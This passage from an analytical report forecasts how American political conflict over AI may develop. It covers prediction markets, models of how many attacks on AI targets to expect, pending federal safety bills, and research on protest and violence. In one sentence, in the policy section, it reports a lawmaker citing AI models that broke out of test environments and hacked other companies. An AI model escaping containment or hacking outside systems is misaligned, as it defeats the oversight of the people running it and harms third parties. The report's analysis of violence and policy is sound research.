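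The project's researchers therefore asked competing teams to give a probability for each possible number of deaths instead of one best guess. Teams had to forecast every country and month from July 2024 to June 2025 before anyone knew the results, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024). This format rewards teams that see a small chance of disaster, even when peace is the most likely outcome. In an earlier competition, Paola Vesco and colleagues (2022) found that a combination of the entries beat the average entry, which is a good reason to use several methods when forecasting conflict over AI.

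These systems work over short periods. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a rival model against ViEWS, uses six-month periods and argues that forecasts of this kind are probably not reliable 12 months ahead. The forecast of armed conflict over AI covers ten years. ViEWS also predicts how many people will die but not what the fighting will be about, so it can't distinguish a war over AI from any other war.

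### What do forecasting platforms show?

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects median predictions from Metaculus, a site that combines its members' estimates, and Manifold, where people bet play money. Its latest figures date from 26 June 2026, before the midterms. The table compares them with 8 March prices from Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* and related Manifold questions. Where both columns have a figure, the questions appear to be the same.

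| Question | Manifold, 8 March | AI Digest, 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a central issue in the 2026 midterms | 42% | 58% |
| AI is one of voters' top five issues for the 2028 election | 66% | 68% |
| AI is one of voters' top three issues by the end of 2028 | | 73% |
| AI is a highly partisan issue in the 2028 campaign | 50% | |
| AI policy is a partisan issue in the US before 2030 | 70% | 63% |
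| 100,000 people join a protest against AI before 2030 | | 76% |
| Terrorists attack to hinder AI progress by the end of 2028 | | 64% |

Two of these probabilities can't both be right if the questions use the same definition. Any issue in the top three is also in the top five, so a top-three ranking can't be more likely than a top-five ranking. The questions may rely on different polls, but a reader who saw only one of them wouldn't notice the inconsistency.

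The midterms question shows why definitions matter. Manifold's *AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms* depends on a columnist's later review of the year, and one user complained that it had "no criteria for falsification". More than half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor, but AI decided few races, so the columnist could reasonably answer either way. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a better question from the exchange Kalshi. That market lists the restrictions that would count, such as limits on how companies train language models, and stood at 32 percent in March 2026.

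Forecasts of violence vary even more with the wording of the question. On 19 April 2026, Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89 percent. It counts even attacks that guards stop before they do much damage. Manifold's *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked*, which covers almost the same period, stood at 25 percent in October 2025. It requires a manifesto or similar evidence that the attackers wanted to address the risks of AI.

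The attacks of April 2026 fell between those two dates, but they probably explain only part of the gap. Over a similar period, traders raised the probability on Manifold's *Will there be a terrorist attack against OpenAI before 2027?* only from 17 percent in December to 26 percent on 19 April. That question requires a death, and no such attack was known by early December.

Some of these prices are also based on very few people's bets. Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* stood at 7 percent in June, but only three people had traded on it. The platforms are more useful for broad political questions, on which more people bet, than for rare kinds of attack.

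### How have earlier predictions turned out?

The Brier score measures how close a forecast probability was to what happened. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 20 percent chance that AI would be at least as big a political issue as abortion by 2028. If that happens, his forecast's Brier score will be (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would get. If it doesn't, his score will be (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

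According to a user's comment on Manifold's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*, Alexander has conceded that the prediction failed if a survey on the subject is right. Traders mostly agreed, and on 8 March 2026 they put the chance that AI will be at least as big an issue at 82 percent. But another user guessed that if pollsters offered no list of answers, about 1 percent of people would name AI as the biggest issue and about 10 percent abortion. The question's author decides the outcome, so the score depends on which kind of poll the author finds convincing. One bad score is also weak evidence about a forecaster, because events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five.

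Many of the more interesting predictions about AI politics came without probabilities. After the 2024 elections, a commenter in an online discussion of AI risk predicted that Republicans would become accelerationists, that Democrats would move towards AI safety, and that between 10 and 50 percent of the public would want to ban AI whatever the consequences.

The commenter was right about Donald Trump and about which party's voters would worry more. However, Republican voters have not become accelerationists, since only 9 percent of them say the government regulates AI too much. In Congress, the parties clearly differ on data centres but not on safety. The poll result closest to support for a ban is that 30 percent of Americans want companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. That is within the predicted range of 10 to 50 percent, but the range is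 wide and the demand is milder than a ban.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash would stigmatise AI research and slow it down. He also polled his Twitter followers, and about 69 percent of the 1,106 who gave an estimate saw more than a 20 percent chance of a strong, organised backlash within 20 years, a higher figure than he had expected. Miller was right that people would organise against AI, and they did so within a few years. But so far he has been mostly wrong about their reasons and about the effect on research. Most opponents of data centres complain about water, electricity and noise, which are practical objections more than moral ones, and companies have kept releasing more capable systems.

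Saunders wrote in February 2026 that the public was "not yet clearly sorted" into camps for and against AI, and that sorting among ordinary voters was "further off". That has held up, since the polls have not quite met the threshold for sorting. But "further off" would be correct whether voters sorted in 2027 or 2037, so nobody can give that forecast a Brier score.

These examples probably make forecasters look better than they are, because people who wrongly predicted calm about AI, or a grand coalition in favour of it, have little reason to mention their forecasts.

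### Will there be a durable cleavage by 2036?

The only presidential elections left before the end of 2036 are those of 2028, 2032 and 2036, so a cleavage that lasts through three in a row must exist within two years. Three things have to happen, and the probability given for each is conditional on those listed before it having happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this input changes |
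|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays a leading issue | 40% | 65% | 85% | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| The parties take opposite sides by 2028 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 3.9% to 9.1% |
| The split survives all three elections, with the same social group and shared identity behind it | 5% | 20% | 40% | 1.6% to 13.0% |
| Product of all three | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24% | |

The middle estimate is 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.065, or 6.5 percent.

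**Will AI stay a leading issue?** The middle value is close to the platforms' figure for AI being a top-five issue in 2028. The platforms don't cover later elections, but if AI matters that much in 2028, new systems will probably keep it in the news. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire supports a high value, expecting AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 election because capabilities are improving so fast. However, it was not on Gallup's list of voters' main concerns when the essay came out. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht supports a low value, doubting that AI will come to rank beside the cost of living or abortion. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues.

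**Will the parties take opposite sides?** The middle value is 50 percent, the odds traders gave in March that AI would be a highly partisan issue in the 2028 campaign. The high value is 70 percent, their odds that AI would be a partisan issue before 2030, which is generous because that forecast allows an extra year. A low value would be right if more Republicans turned against data centres or if Democrats nominated someone friendly to the AI industry.

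**Will the split survive?** This is the hardest step because few issues have reordered American parties and the people who lose from AI don't yet form a stable group. The parties could also switch sides on AI again, especially if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028. The high value, 40 percent, allows for a generation of young workers who blame AI for a bad start to their careers and keep voting on that basis. The climate dispute has divided the parties for more than three elections, but it only partly supports a high value because it added to an existing division instead of creating a new one.

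Survival affects the forecast most. Changing its value from low to high multiplies the result by eight, while the other two inputs change it by a factor of about two. Following the same voters for several years should therefore improve the forecast more than measuring AI's exact rank in next year's issue polls.

The extremes in the bottom row would be right only if all three inputs were wrong in the same direction. This could happen because one event can affect all three. Large job losses that most people blamed on AI would make the issue more important, give the parties a reason to divide over it, and give the people who lost out something in common. Multiplying the inputs also leaves out the possibility that a cleavage forms around a church, a union or another mass organisation without a clear split between the parties. Including that possibility adds perhaps half a percentage point, which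 brings the estimate to 7 percent.

### How many attacks should we expect in 2027?

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of attacks in a year, provided that attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ attacks a year, the chance of exactly k attacks is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1.

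This estimate uses a count of three attacks for 2026, those on Sam Altman's home, the Indianapolis councillor's home and the AI offices in Montreal. It excludes the Berlin sabotage because an organisation may have directed it. In a Poisson model with λ = 3, the chances of no attacks, one attack and two attacks are 5, 15 and 22 percent, and the chance of three or more is about 58 percent.

The model's assumptions are doubtful. Attacks may not be independent, for example. The two American attacks came four days apart. If three attacks fell on random days of the year, two of them would be that close only about 6 percent of the time. The alleged motives differed, so the timing is not good evidence that one attack inspired the other, but both attackers could have been responding to the same heated public argument. The ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes attackers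 who mostly act alone or in small cells but converge on similar targets.

Forecasters can allow for clustering by using the negative binomial distribution, which lets the count vary more from year to year. The one in the table has the same average of three attacks but twice the variance. This makes both quiet years and very bad years more likely, while the chance of at least three attacks falls to 50 percent.

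A copycat effect could also raise the average. Suppose each attack, including each copycat attack, inspires an average of 0.25 more. The average then rises from three attacks to four, and the chance of three or more rises to 76 percent. A general rise in violence could have a similar effect. WaterISAC's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the U.S* reports that attacks and plots of all kinds rose 27 percent in 2025, and Just Security reports a rise of at least 34 percent in targeted violence.

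| Assumption for 2027 | Average | No attacks | Three or more | Seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attacks at the 2026 rate | 3 | 5% | 58% | 3% |
| Same average, but clustered | 3 | 13% | 50% | 9% |
| One 2026 case turns out not to count | 2 | 14% | 32% | Under 1% |
| Four attacks a year, from copycats or a worse climate | 4 | 2% | 76% | 11% |
| Better reporting, or a rise that began in April | 4.5 | 1% | 83% | 17% |

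Changes in reporting can change the number of recorded attacks even if behaviour stays the same. GNET notes that earlier attacks on technology often went unnoticed until April 2026. If researchers found half of the relevant attacks in 2026 and find three-quarters next year, an average of 3 recorded attacks a year would become 4.5. The forecast would also be 4.5 if attacks have become more frequent since April and the earlier rate no longer applies. The Soufan Center describes opposition before the spring as largely symbolic, and three attacks in the eight months since April are equivalent to 4.5 a year.

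The count of attacks depends as much on definitions as on reporting. International Business Times' *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows. Protesters Broke Into a Microsoft Construction Site* (2026) reported that protesters broke into a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam in November. This report does not count entering a site to protest as an attack, but a researcher who did would start from a count of four.

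Even a large jump next year would be weak evidence of a trend. ISD counted two American attacks and plots linked to traditionally left-wing causes in 2024 and seven in 2025. If the true rate had been the same in both years, there would still have been about a 9 percent chance that seven or more of the nine incidents fell in 2025. A database with a dozen categories should therefore show a jump like that in one of them fairly often. Specialists also argue over counts this small. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, dispute a report on left-wing violence and warn that mistakes in such work can contribute to false stories about who is dangerous.

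### Estimates for the five outcomes

All the figures in this table are judgements. Each range covers the values a careful person could defend with the same evidence, and is not a statistical margin of error.

| Outcome | Best estimate | Range | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised lobbying by both sides, repeated in the 2028 cycle | 92% | 80–97% | Large new donations to both networks in 2027 | A federal law that both sides accept; the main donors leave |
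| Partisan sorting by the end of 2028 | 75% | 55–90% | Presidential nominees who take opposite sides on AI | More Republicans join Josh Hawley; pro-AI Democrats gain influence |
| Durable cleavage by the end of 2036 | 7% | 2–15% | Voters change party over AI; heavy job losses that people blame on it | A 2028 campaign that hardly mentions AI; a new president who reverses the party's position |
| Scattered violence by the end of 2028 | 75% | 55–90% | An attacker who cites an earlier attack; officials who close legal routes | Courts find other motives; binding local rules on data centres |
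| A killing in such an attack by the end of 2028 | 25% | 10–45% | More attacks on homes and people | Attackers keep to empty buildings and equipment |
| Organised armed conflict by the end of 2036 | 0.5% | 0.05–2% | State governments or parts of an army take opposite sides; an existing armed group makes AI its main cause | Laws or treaties on AI that both sides trust |

The lobbying estimate is for a repeat in 2028. Leading the Future already has about twice the required $10 million. Its opponents would have to raise more money, but their donors have just seen many of their preferred candidates win. The most likely reason for missing the threshold is a settlement in Congress that makes another campaign seem pointless.

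The estimate for partisan sorting is high partly because there will be so many polls. Any two organisations can meet the threshold with any one question about slowing or restricting AI, and they have two years and a presidential campaign to do it. The partisan gap in general opinion of AI is already close to the threshold. Saunders cites figures from spring 2026 in which 56 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans viewed AI unfavourably, a gap of 23 points, although disliking AI is not the same as wanting to restrict it. The issue could still unite voters across party lines. Saunders notes that the early revolts over data centres were more rural and Republican than Democratic, and that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half of their city council over a data centre.

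One useful sign will be whether pro-AI Democrats keep any influence over the party platform before the 2028 convention. If they lose it all, Democratic voters will get a much clearer cue about AI from their party. Another will be whether the triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified in state legislatures appear in Congress.

Scattered violence requires only three attacks worldwide in a single year. There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that three of the 2026 attacks will still count once courts have ruled and researchers have applied a strict definition. If they don't, the true rate is closer to two a year, and the chance that either 2027 or 2028 reaches three is about 54 percent. The combined probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.54, or about 72 percent. Better reporting and copycat attacks would both raise this, so 75 percent is a reasonable estimate. Because the threshold is so low, this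 does not imply widespread terrorism.

The estimate for a killing assumes six attacks over the next two years, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a death. The chance of at least one fatal attack is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The 5 percent figure is mostly a guess. Nobody has died so far, and decades of attacks over animal research caused no known deaths, but shots fired into a home can easily kill someone.

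The evidence is weakest for armed conflict. The estimate of 0.5 percent is close to the upper limit of about 0.6 percent per decade derived from civil wars in rich countries, because the reasons to raise and lower that figure roughly cancel out. AI Digest lists a 22 percent chance of a military operation before 2031 that aims to slow AI development. A strike by one government on another's data centres would not count toward the estimate here, but it could be far more dangerous than anything in the table.

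## How would the conflict affect safety governance?

As the conflict over AI has grown, members of the US Congress have proposed stronger safety laws, but Congress has not passed any. Partisan sorting is probably the main long-term danger to safety policy, because a new government can easily undo rules that the other party made alone. Violence could also discredit lawful critics of AI, although the attacks of 2026 don't seem to have reduced support for regulation.

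### Where US policy stands

In June 2026 Donald Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models by executive order, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The legal publication Lawfare explained in an October analysis that the order lets developers give the government access up to 30 days before release and creates no licensing requirement. But that same June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

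The White House has since gone further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Much of the argument in Congress has been about pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, with two more backers from each party, published a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have put a three-year block on state laws on the development of AI models. It would also have required large developers to address risks before releasing a model and to report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

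Members of both parties objected to the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling pre-emption a "non-starter".

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It still aimed for uniform national standards rather than a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, Trahan had revised it to leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte no longer formally backed it, though the two were still talking.

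| Proposal | Backers | What it would do | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft (June) | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, original (July) | Obernolte (Republican), with cosponsors from both parties | Require transparency, incident reports and independent audits | Sets uniform national standards |
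| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Let the government block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Allows stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require government approval before release | Allows stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside companies, set binding standards and make developers liable for some harms | Allows stronger ones |

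The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require the company to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Maloy's defense of the bill was more modest. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she said companies should show that they have "done their homework" before wide release, and that Utah and other states should be free to set their own safeguards.

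Other Republicans have supported different bills. In July, Nathaniel Moran joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In September, Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). John Kennedy planned another "kill switch" bill. At least seven Republicans backed or announced a frontier safety proposal in 2026, but they split their support among six different proposals.

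None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers but will still need Republican votes. If they hold 54 Senate seats, for example, even a united party would need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required, and 13 to override a Trump veto.

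### Does public pressure lead to regulation?

The change in how federal bills treat state laws is the best evidence that political pressure works. The bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws. Voters then rejected data centres across the country, and AI companies' super PACs lost the general-election contest they had spent the most on. None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

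But the sponsors mostly give other reasons for their bills. Jacobs cited AI models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Moran and Lieu's bill also followed a cyber incident, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Senator Schiff (2026) relied on warnings from researchers and executives in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and welcomed the biggest AI companies' requests for regulation. These incidents and warnings might have led to bills even without a protest movement.

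Public pressure probably has more effect on whether politicians can ignore an incident. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reviews research that supports this. Studies of the American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements found that protest rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies. Critics of AI now have both, and their opponents in the industry are divided.

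Pressure for quick action can also favour laws that are easy to explain over laws that would work. A "kill switch" helps only if someone notices the danger in time and the system isn't also running elsewhere, even though it sounds reassuring. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect even the bills proposed at the time to advance.

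### Deadlock and reversal

US AI policy has already reversed once with a change of president. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. Climate policy has reversed more often. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Companies have little reason to reorganise their research around a rule they expect to disappear within four years.

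The SAFE AI Act could run into this problem because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029, when the next president takes office. A president who disliked the law could appoint a Commerce Secretary who barely used it. The emergency power to halt a dangerous model would be available almost immediately, but the current administration would have to be willing to use it.

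Still, a partisan law can survive a change of power. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 even though they controlled Congress and the presidency. Governments also reverse their own policies. Trump's administration began by deregulating AI, and within a year and a half it was making a company withdraw its models. A bad enough incident might push any government to intervene, whatever its party had promised.

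Deadlock hurts both sides because accelerationists want one national standard, which only Congress can securely provide, and safety advocates want binding federal rules. The two sides could make a deal in which strong federal standards replace state laws. The obstacle is a milder form of the commitment problem that can lead countries to war. Once states had given up their power to regulate, a later federal government could weaken the standards and the states could do nothing about it.

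Safety, consumer and family-policy groups warned senators in a September letter not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Such a trade would be safer if the states automatically regained their powers when the federal standards lapsed or a court struck them down.

### Power bills, jobs and catastrophic risk

A broad movement against AI could win laws that do little about catastrophic risk. The clearest example is local restrictions on data centres, which do not stop a company from training the same model elsewhere. Politicians have also learned that they can win elections by campaigning on data centres without mentioning superintelligence. If AI caused large job losses, Congress might focus mostly on unemployment pay and retraining, which would help the people affected but not make AI systems easier to control.

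So far this has not happened in the main federal bills, which all deal directly with dangerous models. The September letter is also encouraging for safety advocates. Its signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which works mainly on preventing human extinction. Yet they asked first for mandatory government standards and independent evaluations of advanced AI. They described child-safety rules for chatbots as important, but did not include them in their minimum demands.

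AI safety and data-centre legislation do not always compete. New York has both a law on frontier AI safety and a pause on large data centres. Data-centre bills are probably more likely to displace safety legislation where legislators have little time or expertise, since a popular data-centre bill can let them say they have dealt with AI.

### What happened after the protests of the 1960s?

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied how peaceful and violent Black-led protests in the United States changed votes between 1960 and 1972. Wasow counted a county as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants or arrests, depending on the data source, took place within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. He compared exposed counties with similar unexposed ones and also followed the same counties over several elections.

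In counties that were 90 percent White, exposure to nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while exposure to protests where protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. The violence therefore hurt the party more closely aligned with civil rights, whose support the protesters needed.

Places that saw violence might have been turning against the Democrats anyway. Wasow therefore used rainfall in the week after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968 as a natural experiment. Rain keeps people off the streets but has no obvious effect on how they vote seven months later. He estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in mostly White counties. Rain before the assassination, or after the unrest had largely ended, had no significant relationship with the vote.

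A simpler comparison of the same events gives a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neighbouring counties also share weather and political trends, so the rainfall evidence is less precise than it would be if the counties were independent. Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming the violence had reduced the Democratic vote by about two points. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75 percent of the simulations.

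The effect on legislation was mixed. In the week after King's death, Congress passed a Civil Rights Act that met one of the movement's main goals, a ban on housing discrimination, but also included a provision against rioting that conservatives wanted. Wasow also cites research that found more welfare spending after unrest and other research that found more police spending.

These results don't transfer easily to AI. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Blei quotes the political scientist Ryan Enos, who warns that racial attitudes have changed since the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than in recent unrest. There were 137 violent protests in April 1968 alone, compared with a handful of attacks over AI in all of 2026. Wasow's theory is also about a minority trying to persuade a hostile majority, whereas most Americans already want more regulation of AI. Violence might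 therefore change fewer minds about AI, but critics of AI could also lose the majority support they already have.

### Can radicals help moderates?

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest. It might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

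Participants first read about one activist group. The researchers randomly varied whether its demands were moderate or radical, and whether it held peaceful events or used tactics such as damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

People supported the moderate group slightly more if the other group had used radical tactics. The moderate group's average rating rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, which used a different scale. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by much more. In the first experiment, which was about animal rights, that group's rating fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate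 group's gain.

Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment. This is evidence against calling for a permanent ban on AI mainly to make licensing look moderate.

The experiments may exaggerate the benefit of radical tactics. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast easy to see, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues expect that opponents who did so could cancel or even reverse the benefit.

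Other research finds more harm. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* found in six experiments that extreme protest made people identify less with movements, including those for animal rights and against abortion. But people can dislike protesters and still care about the problem. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that concern rose after protests in Germany, with no significant evidence that confrontational tactics reduced it.

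### Britain's experience with Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil disrupted British roads, museums and sports events from 2022 to 2025 to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues studied the group's effects through newspaper coverage and opinion surveys. The group received far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but a news database most often classified the articles under civil unrest or crime. The Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in nearly a third of its articles about the group.

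The protests made politicians talk more about oil and gas licences without turning the public or policymakers against Britain's climate targets. The group stopped its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won, though several other causes could explain the government's change of policy.

Berglund and colleagues are less sure about the effects on the climate movement and on the right to protest. In 2023 Parliament created new protest offences, and in 2024 a court sentenced five of the group's activists to between four and five years in prison. The stricter protest laws also apply to peaceful groups. Disruption by a group such as StopAI could similarly draw more attention to one demand and do little damage to public support for regulation, but lead to tougher policing of all protesters.

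### What did the attacks of April 2026 change?

Some supporters of the industry quickly blamed AI critics for the attack on Sam Altman's home. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Others replied that AI executives had themselves warned of disaster and mass unemployment. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, said the safety community was not to blame but should actively try to prevent radicalisation.

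Krishnan linked moderates to the attacker, which Simpson and colleagues expect to hurt moderates. The major safety groups condemned the attack at once, which should help people tell them apart from the attacker. An attempt to kill someone is also much more extreme than anything in the experiments, so nobody should expect it to make moderates more popular.

The available polls show no backlash. Annenberg surveyed people in early spring, before the attacks, and again in summer, after them. Between the two surveys, support for more AI regulation grew in both parties, as did opposition to local data centres. Trump's order on model reviews also came less than two months after the attack on Altman's home. But other events could have hidden a small backlash, and nobody died in the attacks. A killing would be much more likely to provoke one, especially if the attacker had worked for a safety organisation.

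Violence can also influence policy through fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative catalogued at least six cases in a year of people threatening or harassing local officials over AI policy or data centres. Frightened officials may avoid public meetings, which removes one of the few places where residents can object lawfully. Police can also discourage peaceful critics by treating protest as a warning sign of terrorism, as one Philadelphia bulletin did, even if the public still agrees with those critics.

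### Should safety advocates join a populist coalition?

Safety advocates disagree about whether to ally with people who are angry about data centres, jobs and technology billionaires, or to keep AI safety a technical issue that both parties can support.

The main argument for a coalition is that it would have more supporters. Few voters rank AI among their top concerns, and even fewer would organise over a model evaluation, but data centres already draw crowds to local meetings. A broad alliance also defeated the proposed freeze on state AI laws in 2025. But its members only had to agree to oppose the freeze, and to pass a law they would also have to agree on what it should require.

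Advocates of the technical approach worry about losing Republican support and control of the agenda. A campaign that attacks billionaires could sound Democratic, and its members might stop campaigning once data centres paid their own power bills. The technical approach has drawbacks too. Obernolte and Trahan won bipartisan support for their June draft, but only with a pre-emption clause that many safety groups opposed.

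For the next two years, a federal AI safety law will need Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough additional Republican votes to override his veto. A coalition that makes Democrats more enthusiastic but drives Republicans away would therefore fail to pass one. A coalition that includes Hawley's supporters, religious conservatives and defenders of states' rights could help, since those groups can reach Republicans who ignore technical experts.

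Advocates who expect dangerous systems within a few years have more reason to accept imperfect allies now, while those who expect a longer contest should care more about keeping the issue out of party politics. In either case, a coalition built around one shared demand, as in the September letter, seems safer than a merger. Each group can keep its own reasons for supporting the demand, and safety advocates do not have to take a position on electricity prices.

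Politicians in both parties are already competing for these voters. According to Hashim and colleagues, Moran has urged Republicans to respond to worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast, and Trahan has argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards.

### Can anything lower the temperature?

**Local consent** has the best record, although the evidence comes from nuclear waste. Finland and Sweden let municipalities veto underground repositories, and one municipality in each country agreed to host a site. In the United States, Congress overrode Nevada's objection to a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, and the repository has never opened. But the Finnish and Swedish municipalities already had nuclear plants, which made them unusually likely to agree. A real veto over data centres would probably reduce local anger, but it would not address objections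 to the AI systems that companies train there.

**Compensation** can backfire if people see it as a bribe. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when they were offered payment. Americans who oppose data centres also ask for very large sums. Money is more likely to help after a community has had a real chance to refuse.

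Temporary pauses and better listening have less evidence behind them. The extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano said that listening to people's concerns could reduce extremism, according to The National. This is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion, and nobody has tested it in conflicts over AI.

**Citizens' assemblies** bring together a random sample of people to hear evidence and make recommendations. In a 2019 experiment by James Fishkin and colleagues, more than 500 American voters discussed divisive issues over a long weekend. Compared with a control group, their policy views moved closer together and they came to dislike the other party less. Assemblies like this help the people who take part, but a few hundred participants are too few to calm a whole country.

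Citizens' assemblies can influence people beyond their own members if governments act on the results. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them, and many members felt betrayed. An assembly on superintelligence could help find rules that both sides accept, but a government that planned to ignore its proposals would do better not to hold one.

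A movement can easily adopt a **code of non-violence**, even without its opponents' agreement. Research that Wasow cites found that nonviolent campaigns around the world succeeded about 53 percent of the time and violent ones about 26 percent. Those figures don't prove that non-violence causes success, since campaigns may turn violent because they are already losing. There is even less evidence that a written code prevents attacks, and a strict one can push people out of the movement. The Earth Liberation Front began in Britain in 1992 among members of Earth First! who did not want to give up illegal tactics as the group moved towards the mainstream.

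A code therefore needs some enforcement. Organisers can train members, exclude those who advocate violence, and warn the police about specific threats, as StopAI did in 2025. Companies and governments can help by answering peaceful critics without calling them extremists.
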